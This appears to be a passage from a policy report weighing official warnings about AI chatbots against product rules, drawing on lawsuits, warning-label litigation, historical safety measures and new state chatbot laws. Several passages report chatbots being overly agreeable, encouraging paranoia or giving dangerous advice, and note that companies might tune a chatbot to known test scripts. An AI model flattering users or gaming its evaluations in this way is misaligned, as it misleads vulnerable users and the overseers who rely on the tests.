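These increases don't prove that the warnings of 2025 failed. Chatbots improved and spread to more products over the same period, so use might have risen even faster without the warnings. Authorities also tend to issue warnings because use is rising, so use is likely to increase around the date of a warning whether or not the warning works. Most of the advisories don't ask people to stop using chatbots. An investor who starts asking a chatbot about shares and checks every answer is doing what the FCA recommends, but still adds to the increase.

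The surveys are also too small to detect an effect of realistic size. Suppose a chatbot advisory reduced use by 5.8%, the average effect of the drug advisories that Morrow and colleagues studied. If 20.4% of young people would otherwise have used chatbots for mental health advice, the advisory would lower the figure to 19.2%. Researchers would need about 17,000 people in each of two surveys to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and RAND's survey had 1,009. They would also need a comparison group, or enough earlier surveys to project the trend.

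People's reasons for not using chatbots are only weak evidence that worry keeps them away. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked US adults who never used chatbots why not. Six in ten gave lack of interest as a major reason, followed by concerns about privacy and accuracy. People who aren't interested can easily cite such concerns to explain their choice. Non-users are also mostly older, so even if warnings deterred some of them, this would do little to protect the young people many of the warnings are meant for.

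### Whether people had heard the warnings

None of these surveys evaluates an advisory, because none has a comparison group. They also don't report how many people had heard of the warnings. eSafety's key findings don't mention whether children or their parents knew about the advisory it had published a year earlier, and the results KFF and the Pew Research Center published on chatbots and health in 2026 don't cover awareness of official warnings.

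Without that figure, an authority can't tell why people haven't changed their behavior. If few people have heard its advice, the advice needs more publicity. But if many have heard it and have nowhere else to turn, the money would be better spent on services than on more publicity.

A survey could cheaply measure awareness of a chatbot advisory by asking the same questions as the evaluation of the Western Australian arts campaign. It should also ask about an invented advisory, because people can falsely remember a warning, as many did in the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr. If 35% of people recalled the real advisory and 30% recalled the invented one, probably few had heard of the real one.

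The FCA measured what investors believed just before it published its advice, so it could repeat the survey to see whether fewer people expect compensation. To allow for other influences, it could compare that change with any change in a false belief about AI and money that it had not tried to correct.

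## How warnings act on companies and lawmakers

A warning that no user follows may still have an effect, because companies, judges and legislators read it too. Two recent U.S. episodes partly test this idea. In one, state attorneys general warned AI companies by letter, and some later sued OpenAI. In the other, the Surgeon General published an advisory about social media, and several states passed laws requiring warning labels.

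### The attorneys general's letters

In August 2025, 44 attorneys general sent an open letter to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other chatbot and social media companies. They cited news reports that Meta's internal policies allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, according to 404 Media's *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*. They wrote that regulators had acted too slowly on social media, and added, "If you knowingly harm kids, you will answer for it." Replika, which makes a companion chatbot, replied that it shared their commitment and listed existing protections, such as restricting the app to adults, but did not announce any changes.

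In December, 42 attorneys general made more specific demands of 13 companies. They asked for robust safety testing, recall procedures for products and clear consumer warnings, according to the Connecticut Attorney General's *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General* (2025). They also asked the companies to meet with them and commit to changes by 16 January 2026. Their letter described five fatal incidents, including the suicides of two teenagers.

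Warning letters are not legally binding, but they can matter later in court, because a company that has received a list of deaths will find it harder to claim that it didn't know about the danger.

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice and encourages paranoia, Levy reports in *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026). The states also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and failing to disclose known risks, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages.

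OpenAI replied that it already had parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that the company had introduced ChatGPT for Teens, with stronger safeguards, in August 2026. That was seven months after the deadline set by the attorneys general. Their letters may have contributed to the launch, but OpenAI was also facing Florida's lawsuit and many private ones.

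The December letter probably did not lead to the states' suits. Of the 38 states among its 42 signers, six (16%) had sued OpenAI by mid-October, compared with three (25%) of the 12 states that had not signed. These numbers are too small to show that signers were less likely to sue, and Arizona's attorney general had supported the August letter. Still, if the December letter had been the first step towards a lawsuit, more signers would probably have sued.

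An attorney general can sign a joint letter with very little effort, but suing a large company takes money and staff for years, so the states may have been waiting for a sign that they could win. They got one in August 2026, when Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Levy describes the OpenAI suits as the latest in this series of consumer protection cases. The settlement gave states a good reason to sue OpenAI whether or not they had written to the company.

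### From an advisory to warning labels

In 2023 the Surgeon General, Vivek Murthy, published an advisory on social media and young people's mental health that described possible benefits as well as harms. In it, he called for more research and encouraged policymakers to develop standards for excessive use. In June 2024 he called on Congress to require warning labels on social media platforms.

Four states have passed label laws. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, has sued to stop all of them.

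| State | What platforms must show | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado | Information for under-18s about effects on their health, for example in a pop-up that appears after an hour's use and then every half-hour | A federal judge blocked the law in November 2025, and the state has appealed |
| Minnesota | A mental health warning at each sign-in, which the user must acknowledge | The law took effect in July 2026, but the state held off enforcing it during the lawsuit |
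| California | A mental health warning | NetChoice sued in October 2026, before the law took effect |
| New York | A warning about addictive features | NetChoice sued in November 2026, before the law took effect |

On the day Minnesota's law took effect, MPR News (2026) checked several social media sites and found no labels. So three years after the advisory, none of the four states was enforcing its label law.

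The best evidence that the advisory influenced a law comes from Minnesota. In a committee hearing in March 2025, Representative Zack Stephenson, one of the law's sponsors, cited the Surgeon General's warning and compared social media companies to the tobacco companies of the 1950s and 1960s. The state's lawyers call the law a direct response to the Surgeon General in their *Brief in Support of Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2026). They have a reason to stress the connection, since the advisory makes the label look well founded, but Stephenson drew the same connection before anyone had sued.

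Minnesota might have acted even without the advisory. In 2023 its legislature commissioned its own report on technology and well-being, which drew heavily on Meta's internal surveys. Colorado's legislature passed its law in spring 2024, before Murthy called for labels, so that call can't have prompted it, though the 2023 advisory may have.

### Why a state can publish a warning but may not be able to require one

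The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict or dictate what other people say, but it doesn't stop the government from giving its own advice, even on a question that scientists dispute. NetChoice accepted this distinction in its suit against Minnesota, arguing that the state has many ways to warn residents but can't make platforms deliver the message, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Social Media Health Label Law Hit by NetChoice Suit* (2026).

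Requiring a company to carry a warning is compelled speech. Courts judge such requirements by a lenient or a strict test, depending on what the company must say and in what setting.

| Test | When it applies | What the state must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | A business must disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about what it sells | The disclosure is reasonably related to a government interest and not unduly burdensome |
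| Intermediate scrutiny | Other rules on commercial speech | The rule directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other compelled speech | The rule serves a compelling interest and no less restrictive method would do |

The first test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients who lost their cases would owe no legal fees, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court allowed Ohio to require lawyers to disclose this because nobody could reasonably dispute the fact and leaving it out could mislead clients.

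The Supreme Court limited this approach in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy clinics, including ones opposed to abortion, to tell patients that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court held that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice concerned services the clinics didn't provide and abortion was controversial. California had also required unlicensed centres to state in their advertisements that they were unlicensed, in as many as 13 languages. The Court found this unduly burdensome because the notice could drown out the centre's own message. But it said it was not questioning health and safety warnings "long considered permissible".

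In the social media cases, platforms can cite *NIFLA* to argue that the effect of social media on mental health is controversial, and states can cite it to argue that their labels are ordinary health warnings. A court that requires a warning to be uncontroversial has to decide how much scientific disagreement makes it controversial.

Judge William Martínez of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado blocked the state's law in *Order Granting Plaintiff’s Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). He reasoned that the notices were not commercial speech, because they advertised nothing and required platforms to give opinions on a matter of social and scientific concern. *Zauderer* therefore did not apply, and the law had to pass strict scrutiny. Martínez accepted that the state had a compelling interest in informing young people, but he found that it could have provided the information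 itself or encouraged platforms to do so voluntarily.

Colorado was already working to educate the public. The same law told its education department to build a bank of resources about social media and health, and Martínez counted this against the notices. Phil Weiser, the attorney general who had issued the alert about chatbots that May, argued that public education was no substitute for a notice people see while using a platform. Martínez replied that Weiser had offered no evidence that such a notice would work better. Even if it did, he doubted that the difference would be large enough for the notice requirement to pass strict scrutiny.

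Strict scrutiny is a difficult standard to meet. A judge applying it might consider even the modest benefit of picture warnings on cigarette packs too small to justify compelled speech.

Minnesota is relying on narrower wording. Its lawyers admit that studies have not proved that social media causes poor mental health. They argue that the label mentions only what "some studies have shown", and that the correlation is not controversial even if causation is disputed. They cite a 2024 federal appeals court decision that let a Maryland county make gun dealers hand out leaflets linking access to guns with suicide. NetChoice replies that the harm is the subject of "intense scholarly and social debate", according to MediaPost's *NetChoice Presses Court To Block Minnesota Warning Label Law* (2026).

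Besides industry groups, critics include the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation. It and others told the appeals court in the Colorado case that the required message was "neither factual nor uncontroversial" (MediaPost's *Digital Rights Watchdogs Blast Colorado Warning Label Law* (2026)).

A label that survives in court may be less useful to readers. An earlier sample of Minnesota's wording was "Warning: Social media use may negatively impact your mental health", according to Hoodline's *Tech lobby slaps Minnesota with lawsuit over social media warning popups* (2026). A sentence about what some studies have shown is easier to defend, but teenagers could more easily decide it doesn't apply to them.

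A state defending a label law can cite an earlier advisory as evidence that the label is factual if the court applies the *Zauderer* test. If the court applies strict scrutiny instead, a company can cite the same advisory to show that the state can warn people without using the company's website.

### What this means for warnings on chatbots

States may have a better case for calling a chatbot warning commercial speech, because many users pay the company directly and a warning about the chatbot's answers concerns a particular product. One law made AI developers disclose summaries of their training data, and in March 2026 a federal court in California treated it as a rule on commercial speech. However, Martínez held that a social media platform's choice of posts was expressive, and a company could argue the same about its chatbot's answers.

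If a court did apply *Zauderer*, the easiest message to defend would probably be "You are talking to an AI", since nobody disputes it. But a banner of this kind had no measurable effect in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues. "This chatbot may agree with you even when you are wrong" should also be defensible if tests have shown the model to be sycophantic. A warning that chatbots can cause delusions would be the hardest of the three to defend, because most of the evidence consists of individual cases. The legal test thus favours messages that are certain over those that might protect people more.

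Requiring a label is not always legally safer than restricting the product. In October 2026, a federal appeals court let Florida enforce its restrictions on children's use of social media (Law360, *11th Circ. Says Fla. Can Enforce Social Media Teen Ban*). In June, a judge blocked Nebraska's age checks and parental consent rules but let the state require a dashboard for parents to monitor their children's accounts (MediaPost, *Judge Blocks Social Media Law On First Amendment Grounds*, 2026).

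### A step towards regulation or a substitute for it

Supporters can argue that advisories make stronger rules easier to pass. An advisory collects the evidence in one place and gives legislators a more authoritative source than a news story. Minnesota used the Surgeon General's advisory to argue for its law and then to defend it. Stronger rules can also follow a label law. After passing one, California banned addictive social media features for children, and Meta, TikTok and Google have challenged the ban in court, according to Lecher (2026), in *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*.

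Critics can argue that a warning makes stronger rules less likely. Officials can publish one without confronting a powerful industry or spending much money, and then say they have acted. Legislators may then feel less pressure to do more, and the public may assume somebody has dealt with the problem.

The industry's proposals give this argument some support. On its page about the Colorado case, NetChoice recommends that lawmakers publicise existing parental controls, teach digital literacy and enforce the laws they already have. Minnesota's lawyers accuse it of shifting the blame to parents. NetChoice's members would be unlikely to favour public education over labels if they expected to lose more users that way, though their preference doesn't prove that public education fails.

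Companies can also use warnings as a legal defence. In 1992 the US Supreme Court held that the federal law requiring cigarette labels barred some suits that accused tobacco companies of failing to warn smokers. An AI company with a prominent warning could argue that its users knew the risk. OpenAI already lists break reminders among its protections. A clear warning would weaken the states' claim that OpenAI did not disclose known risks, but it would do less to answer the claim that ChatGPT itself is too agreeable.

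In a lawsuit, a government advisory is less useful to a company than its own warning would be. The company could argue that the danger was public knowledge, but the plaintiff could reply that the company also knew about it and changed nothing. Its position is especially awkward if it has publicly called its product safe.

Both accounts may be right about different places. An advisory could help pass a law in a state where legislators already want one, and serve as an excuse in a state where they don't. In Minnesota, the legislature's report suggests that legislators were already interested.

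Tracing events in order can rule out some explanations, as the dates do for Murthy's call and Colorado's law, and can turn up direct evidence of influence, such as Stephenson's speech. It can't show which effect is more common or what legislators would have done without the advisory. News reports and leaked company documents alarmed officials as well as the public, so they could have led to both the warnings and the laws.

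People remember the social media advisory, like the famous drug warnings, partly because of what followed it. A fairer test would count how many of the Surgeon General's advisories from the past few decades, including the forgotten ones, were followed by new laws within five years. Researchers could then compare those hazards with similar ones that received as much news coverage but no advisory.

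## Warnings and product rules compared for other hazards

Governments have used both warnings and legal rules to reduce car crashes, child poisonings, falls from windows and payment fraud. Most of the evidence suggests that the rules work better, though few studies compare the two directly.

### Seat belts

By the early 1970s US law required seat belts in new cars, but most drivers didn't wear them. *A controlled study of the effect of television messages* (Robertson, Kelley and colleagues, 1974) tested whether advertising would increase belt use. The researchers used a cable television system, designed for marketing research, that could show different advertisements to different households in the same area. For nine months, one group of households saw messages about seat belts and the other didn't. Observers recorded which drivers were wearing belts, and the researchers used licence plates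 to match drivers to households. Belt use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

This is strong evidence, because both groups had the same roads, police and local news, and nobody had to report their own behaviour. Other US studies had similar results. Fleischer (1972), in *An experiment in the use of broadcast media in highway safety*, concluded from 22,000 vehicle observations that a broadcast campaign had little effect. Waller, Li and colleagues (1984), in *Evaluation of the effect of perception of risk messages*, could not show that brief messages followed up by telephone increased belt use.

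More persistent messages may work better. Suffoletto, Pacella-LaBarbara and colleagues (2022), in *Effectiveness of a Text Message Intervention Promoting Seat Belt Use*, studied 218 young adults who didn't always wear a seat belt. After six weeks of automated text messages, 41% said they always wore one, compared with 20% of the control group. But participants reported their own seat belt use, and the texts may have led some to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

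Seat belt use in the United States rose from 11% in 1981 to almost 85% in 2010 as states made it compulsory, according to *The association of cultural orientation with adherence to social distancing behaviors*. Much else changed over that period. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) gives a better estimate of the laws' effect by comparing states that passed them at different times. A law raised belt use by about 22 percentage points if police could stop drivers for not wearing a belt, and by about 11 points if they could fine only drivers stopped for something else.

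Laws requiring seat belt use apply to drivers rather than carmakers. An earlier rule for carmakers had made belts more widely available. Only 9% of US cars had them in 1963, when they were optional, according to *A Half Century of Attempts to Re-Solve Vehicle Occupant Safety*. But a belt protects only people who fasten it, so the rule depended on users, much as a warning does. Energy-absorbing steering columns and frontal airbags work without the user doing anything. Kahane (2015), of the US road safety agency, estimated that between 1960 and 2012 the steering columns saved about 80,000 lives, frontal airbags about 43,000, and seat belts about 330,000. Most of the lives saved by belts were probably saved after states began to require their use.

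### Poisoning and falls from windows

There is little evidence that telling parents to keep medicines away from children prevents poisonings on its own. In *A controlled field trial of a poisoning prevention method* (1982), Fergusson and colleagues gave families in New Zealand warning stickers for household poisons and found no reduction in poisonings among their children.

Since the early 1970s, the United States has required child-resistant packaging for aspirin, most oral prescription drugs and many other household products. In *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs*, Rodgers (1996) estimated that the packaging cut the death rate from these drugs among children under five by up to 45%, or about 460 deaths from 1974 to 1992. With aspirin included, the packaging saved about 700 children, according to *Child Resistant Packaging Saves Lives*, an alert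 from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission. These aren't independent estimates, because Rodgers worked for the commission. The whole country also got the packaging at once, which left no comparison group. But the commission's analysis allowed for changes in how much medicine people took and for the general decline in accidental deaths among children.

New York City combined education with window guards from the start. In 1972 its health department began a programme called Children Can't Fly, which used a media campaign, door-to-door visits and counselling for families after a fall. It also gave free window guards to families with young children in high-risk areas. Reported falls in the Bronx dropped by half between 1973 and 1975. In 1976 the city required landlords to install guards in apartments where children aged ten or under lived.

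*New York City's window guard policy* (Toprani, Robinson and colleagues, 2018) associates the window guard rule with a 96% decrease in child window falls from 1978 to 1980. The city had around 100 falls a year in the 1970s, according to the NYC Health Department. It reported three preventable falls in 2002, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Columbia Study Shows Ethnic Disparities In Injuries Due To Falls From Buildings*.

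The early drop in the Bronx doesn't show what education could have done without the free guards. The law then made landlords responsible for installing guards, including for families no health worker had visited. The guards protect children even if their parents have never heard of the danger.

### Payment fraud

Britain's fraud campaigns are the most recent comparison and the closest to the financial risks of chatbots. One type of fraud is the authorised push payment scam, in which a criminal tricks someone into sending a bank transfer. The National Audit Office's *Progress combatting fraud* (2022) reported that at least ten separate government fraud campaigns were running in October 2022 and warned that their slightly different messages might confuse people. The government's unified campaign first ran paid advertisements in February and March 2024, according to Modern Civil Service's *Stop!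 Think Fraud* (2024).

In experiments, the new campaign reduced the number of people who fell for scams by 27% at first and by 8% six weeks later. BioCatch's *A good start with a missed landing* reports these figures from a government evaluation. BioCatch argues that public messages aren't enough, but it has a commercial interest in that view because it sells fraud detection to banks. The banks' campaign agency wrote in an award entry, PRWeek's *Take Five to Stop Fraud*, that years of warnings "had become wallpaper", though an agency also benefits from describing earlier campaigns as stale.

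*Do Awareness Campaigns Reduce Financial Fraud?* (Jensen, Gerlings and Ferwerda, 2024) tested whether a warning reduced actual fraud in Denmark. The bank Spar Nord had sent customers over 40 a message through its online banking portal, telling them to hang up if a caller asked for personal information or login codes. The study compared fraud among older and younger customers before and after the message, and separately compared customers just above and below the age limit. It found no significant effect in any model, even though 149 of the 247 victims in the data had lost money through the kind of telephone scam the message described. With so few victims, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

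Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to reimburse scam victims, with the cost split equally between the firm that sent the money and the firm that received it. In 2023, firms that had signed up to the earlier voluntary code reimbursed 68% of their customers' losses, while most other firms together reimbursed 17%.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the payments regulator commissioned, covers the first year of the new duty.

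| Measure | Before the duty | After the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Value of scams per month | 2023 average | About 21% lower |
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Share of losses reimbursed | 54% | 65% |
| Losses to international scams, which the duty doesn't cover | £21 million (2023) | £60 million (2025) |

The fall in value is about £73 million a year, and the number of payments fell by about 4,900 a month. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* reports a fall of "nearly 35,000" scams, but that looks like the monthly number of payments that remained.

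Frontier Economics had no comparison group because the duty applied to every firm at once. The government's advertising campaign also began that year, but a national campaign should have reduced fraud at all banks by roughly similar proportions. Instead, the five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut their rates by 52% to 94%, while the five that had received the least cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with unusually high rates might have improved anyway, by chance or because they had more room to improve. In interviews, one firm called the duty "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls, which strengthens the case for the duty.

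Firms responded with closer monitoring, payment delays, specialist teams and more targeted warnings. Only 24% of consumers knew about the reimbursement policy in January 2025, so few could have acted on it, but banks were still screening their payments. The regulator also began publishing each large bank's fraud record in 2023, but Frontier Economics found little evidence that this directly changed what firms or customers did.

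The total benefit is less certain than the fall in fraud. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which leaves a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. Adding an assumed £18 million for scams that victims had not yet reported, and subtracting the £39 million rise in international scams, changes the result to between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. But the duty may not have caused all of that rise, and fraud might have grown without the duty.

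### The general case for changing the product

Safety engineers use the hierarchy of controls to rank measures by how reliably they protect people. Removing the hazard ranks highest, followed by replacing it with something safer, putting up a physical barrier, changing people's behaviour through training and warnings, and giving them protective equipment. A window guard is a barrier, so it ranks above a leaflet about falls because it still protects a child when a parent is asleep or cooking and cannot keep watch.

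Thomas Frieden, then head of the CDC, proposed a similar ranking for public health in *A framework for public health action* (2010). His health impact pyramid has social and economic conditions at the base. Above them are changes that make healthy choices the default, then lasting protections such as vaccines, then medical care, with counselling and education at the top. Measures nearer the base generally reach more people and require less effort from each person. Frieden still recommended action at every level, partly because the most powerful measures can be the hardest to enact politically.

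Neither ranking always holds. The warnings about aspirin and infant sleep probably worked, but parents needed to follow them for only a few years, whereas drivers have to fasten their seat belts on every trip for life.

In *The i-frame and the s-frame* (2022), the behavioural scientists Nick Chater and George Loewenstein argue that measures aimed at individuals usually have small effects and draw attention and support away from changes to the system, which is why companies often promote them. In six earlier experiments by Loewenstein and two colleagues, offering people a green-energy "nudge" reduced their support for a carbon tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers explained how little the nudge would achieve and made the tax seem less costly. An authority might therefore avoid some of this problem by saying plainly that its warning is not enough, as eSafety's commissioner did about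 chatbots.

The British fraud campaign is a partial counterexample, because the reimbursement duty came into force in the same year. But the National Audit Office had earlier reported criticism of the Home Office for relying on voluntary measures by companies. Warnings and voluntary promises may have delayed the duty.

### Why a warning doesn't excuse a bad design

US product-liability law has moved in the same direction. In 1965 the American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence many courts, wrote that a seller could assume people would read and follow a warning. Under its 1998 summary, *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a company generally has to design a danger out of a product if it reasonably can, and can't just warn about a significant danger that it leaves in.

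The Texas Supreme Court applied this principle in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez* (1998). A mechanic tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, despite a prominent label on the tyre warning against this. The tyre exploded and severely injured him. The court upheld the finding that the design was defective, because a safer design was available and the warning didn't make up for the failure to use it.

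To hold a company liable under this principle, an injured person usually has to show that a reasonable alternative design existed and would have reduced the harm. If there is no such design, a good warning may be all the law requires. A British fraud victim has an easier task, because the bank generally owes reimbursement even if it couldn't have stopped the payment.

### The limits of product rules

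People can defeat safety devices. Of the incidents the CDC described, 18% involved a child-resistant cap that someone had not closed properly, and 25% involved medicine that someone had moved to another container. A 1986 survey found that pharmacists sometimes didn't know the packaging law, according to CPSC's *Child Resistant Containers Save Childrens Lives*. Customers may also ask for ordinary caps. Cars of the 1974 model year generally would not start until people in the front seats fastened their belts. Many drivers disconnected the device, and Congress ended the requirement in October 1974. Criminals also adapt, which may explain part of the rise in international scams.

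A safer product might also make people careless. Kip Viscusi, an economist, argued in *The Lulling Effect* (1984) that child-resistant caps led parents to take less care with medicines, including those without the caps. Parents may have become somewhat less careful, but Rodgers still found fewer deaths from the drugs with safer packaging. Cohen and Einav found no significant evidence that seat belt laws made drivers more reckless.

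British banks rejected only 3% of reimbursement claims on the grounds that the customer had not taken enough care, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). This figure is limited evidence that customers were careful, since firms told Frontier Economics that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless.

Rules also take time. The British regulator first consulted on mandatory reimbursement in November 2021, nearly three years before it took effect. Redesigned products then take time to replace the old ones. Australian officials expected better seat belts to take many years to spread, so they ran a television campaign on adjusting existing belts in the meantime, according to the Australian Department of Infrastructure's *The Use of Television Publicity to Modify Seat Belt Wearing Behaviour*.

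The hardest cases are features that help some people and harm others. A cap that a three-year-old cannot open may also be too hard for an adult with arthritis to open, so the US rule requires packaging that CPSC's *Poison Prevention Packaging* (2005) calls "child-resistant and adult-friendly". Airbags save many adults, but they killed more than 290 people, many of them children, in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. Carmakers made airbags less forceful, while safety campaigns told parents to put children in the back seat. The campaigns complemented the redesign, which could not quickly fix the cars already on the road.

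Product rules can also lead to better warnings. A bank that will have to pay for a scam has a reason to phone a customer before a suspicious transfer goes through. Staff described this to Frontier Economics as "breaking the spell". The call reaches the person at risk while they can still easily cancel the payment. The UK government's *Fraud Strategy 2026 to 2029* continues to combine the two approaches, pairing a broader awareness campaign with measures by banks, telephone companies and online platforms.

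### What is different about chatbots

To pass testing, a child-resistant cap must stop at least 85% of a panel of young children from opening it within five minutes, and at least 80% even after a demonstration. At least 90% of a panel of older adults must also be able to open and close it. Caps made later from the same mould will behave the same way.

Because companies update chatbots often, a rule would need to require new tests after each important change, or hold the company responsible for results without specifying the design, as the fraud duty does. Frequent updates also let a company give nearly all its users a safer version within days, whereas old cars can stay on the road for decades after a carmaker improves its designs.

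A chatbot also behaves differently from one conversation to the next. It may handle a single message about suicide well and respond badly to the same message after weeks of intimate conversation. Testers can try thousands of conversations but not every possible one, and a company that knows the test scripts may improve its chatbot's behaviour on those scripts more than elsewhere.

Defining the harm is the most difficult problem. A regulator can count poisoned children and stolen pounds, but it can't easily say how much comfort from a chatbot is too much. The same warm reply might help one lonely person through a bad night and encourage another to withdraw from friends. A rule against all warmth would be easy to test, but it would deprive the first person of that help. If the rule instead banned "harmful dependence", companies and courts would have to decide what the term means.

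Rules are easier to write for narrower failures, such as giving a child instructions for self-harm or stating the wrong tax allowance. Reimbursement would suit the tax mistake best, although the user would still have to show that they relied on the chatbot's answer.

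## Product rules for chatbots and what they have changed

US state legislators introduced about 100 chatbot bills in 2026, and 16 states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. Several states focused on children because a White House order discouraging burdensome state AI laws made an exception for child safety. Australia, China and the European Union have also written rules for chatbots.

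Some of these rules change what a chatbot does or who can use it. Others only require the company to show a message, which, like any other warning, depends on the user to heed it.

| Duty | Examples | A warning by another name? |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to an AI | New York, California, EU | Yes |
| Remind users to take a break | California, main federal bill, China's draft | Yes |
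| Refer users in crisis to a helpline | New York, California, Australia | Partly: the company must detect the crisis, but the user must call |
| Do not pose as a therapist | Illinois and other states | Partly: it removes a false claim, but the replies may stay the same |
| Check users' ages | Australia, Colorado, California from 2027 | No |
| Limit sexual or manipulative features | Australia (sexual content), California from July 2027 | No |
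| Limit children's time on the chatbot | California from July 2027 | No |
| Get approval before sale | US, for chatbots sold as medical devices | No |

New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires a reminder that the user is not talking to a human at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. Someone who talks to a companion for two hours every night sees the reminder only at the start of each conversation. Two Virginia bills, which the legislature sent for study, would have required a pop-up every 30 minutes, and JCOTS recommends a break reminder every two hours. JCOTS cites no trial that compared these intervals, and the experiments with banners suggest that the message itself has little effect.

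The EU's AI Act has required a similar disclosure since August 2026, unless it is obvious that the user is dealing with an AI. That exception may cover most conversations with well-known chatbots. The Act also bans AI systems that cause significant harm through manipulation. This limits what the product may do, though a regulator would have to prove both the manipulation and the harm.

Crisis protocols are more promising because the user sees the helpline number at the moment they may need it. China's internet regulator went further in draft rules published in December 2025. If a user threatened suicide, a person would have to take over the conversation, and the company would have to notify a guardian or emergency contact.

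Illinois has barred companies from offering therapy through AI since August 2025. Licensed therapists can still use AI for paperwork and similar support. The law clearly covers an app sold as an AI therapist, but probably not a general-purpose chatbot that gives the same advice without the label. The FCA has the same problem with financial advice. States can sometimes use older laws instead. JCOTS reports that Pennsylvania's medical board sued Character.AI in May 2026 over a chatbot called "Emilie" that presented itself as a "Doctor of Psychiatry".

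### California replaces its reminders

California has moved from a law based largely on messages to one that regulates the chatbot's design. SB 243 became law on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA SB243*, 2025) and took effect in January 2026. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. For users known to be minors, it also required disclosure that the chatbot was an AI, a break reminder every three hours, and measures against sexually explicit content.

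Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill that autumn, the California Legislature's *AB 1064* (2025). It would have kept children from using any companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversations. Newsom objected that it could amount to a ban for young people.

On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that the law defines a companion chatbot by what it can do, not by how the company markets it. The law therefore probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, which matters because far more children use those than chatbots marketed as companions.

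From July 2027, the law will require companies that allow children to use their chatbots to limit children's use by default to one hour at a time and two hours a day (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026). Companies will also have to turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers. Only a parent with a linked account will be able to change these settings.

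The companies will also have to take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from doing 14 things when it talks to a child. These include expressing romantic interest, claiming to be conscious, discouraging the child from taking breaks, encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support, and using "excessive praise or flattery".

These rules have gaps. The two-hour limit applies to each company separately, so a child with accounts at three companies could chat for six hours a day. Courts will also have to decide how much praise is excessive and which measures are reasonable.

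The crisis rules are weaker than some news coverage suggested. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that companies will have to alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. But when the threat is imminent, the law lets a company connect the child directly to a crisis line instead. This may be safer for a child whose parents are part of the problem, but some parents will wrongly assume they would be told.

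Adam's Law also appears to leave a six-month gap. It removes SB 243's special duties towards minors on 1 January 2027, but most of the new duties do not start until 1 July. During that time, companies would have no duty under either law to remind children to take a break, though the crisis protocol for all users stays in force.

Industry has influenced both laws. According to JCOTS, many advocacy groups withdrew their support for SB 243 after legislators made changes that companies had requested, including exemptions for smart speakers and video games. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are still seeking exemptions for key products in state laws. OpenAI publicly supported Adam's Law, which suggests that a large company can meet its requirements but is little evidence of how well they will protect children.

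### The federal bills

The Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act passed the House of Representatives in June 2026 and has advanced furthest in Congress. It would require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and to give minors crisis resources and a break reminder after three hours. Nearly all of its chatbot requirements are therefore for messages to users, like those California is replacing.

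Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) identified a competing Senate measure, the Kids Online Safety Act, as an obstacle to the House bill. A Senate committee unanimously approved the act in August (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* reports that the committee advanced four proposals on addictive design and chatbots, and that several senators had called the House package "toothless". The House and Senate would need to agree on one text before either version could become law.

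Other federal bills differ widely. The GUARD Act would ban minors from using AI companions and require companies to verify users' ages. The SAFE BOTs Act would require little more than disclosures, break reminders and a few safety policies, and would block states from passing laws on the same matters. Such a law could leave children in California less protected than they would be without it.

### The Australian sequence

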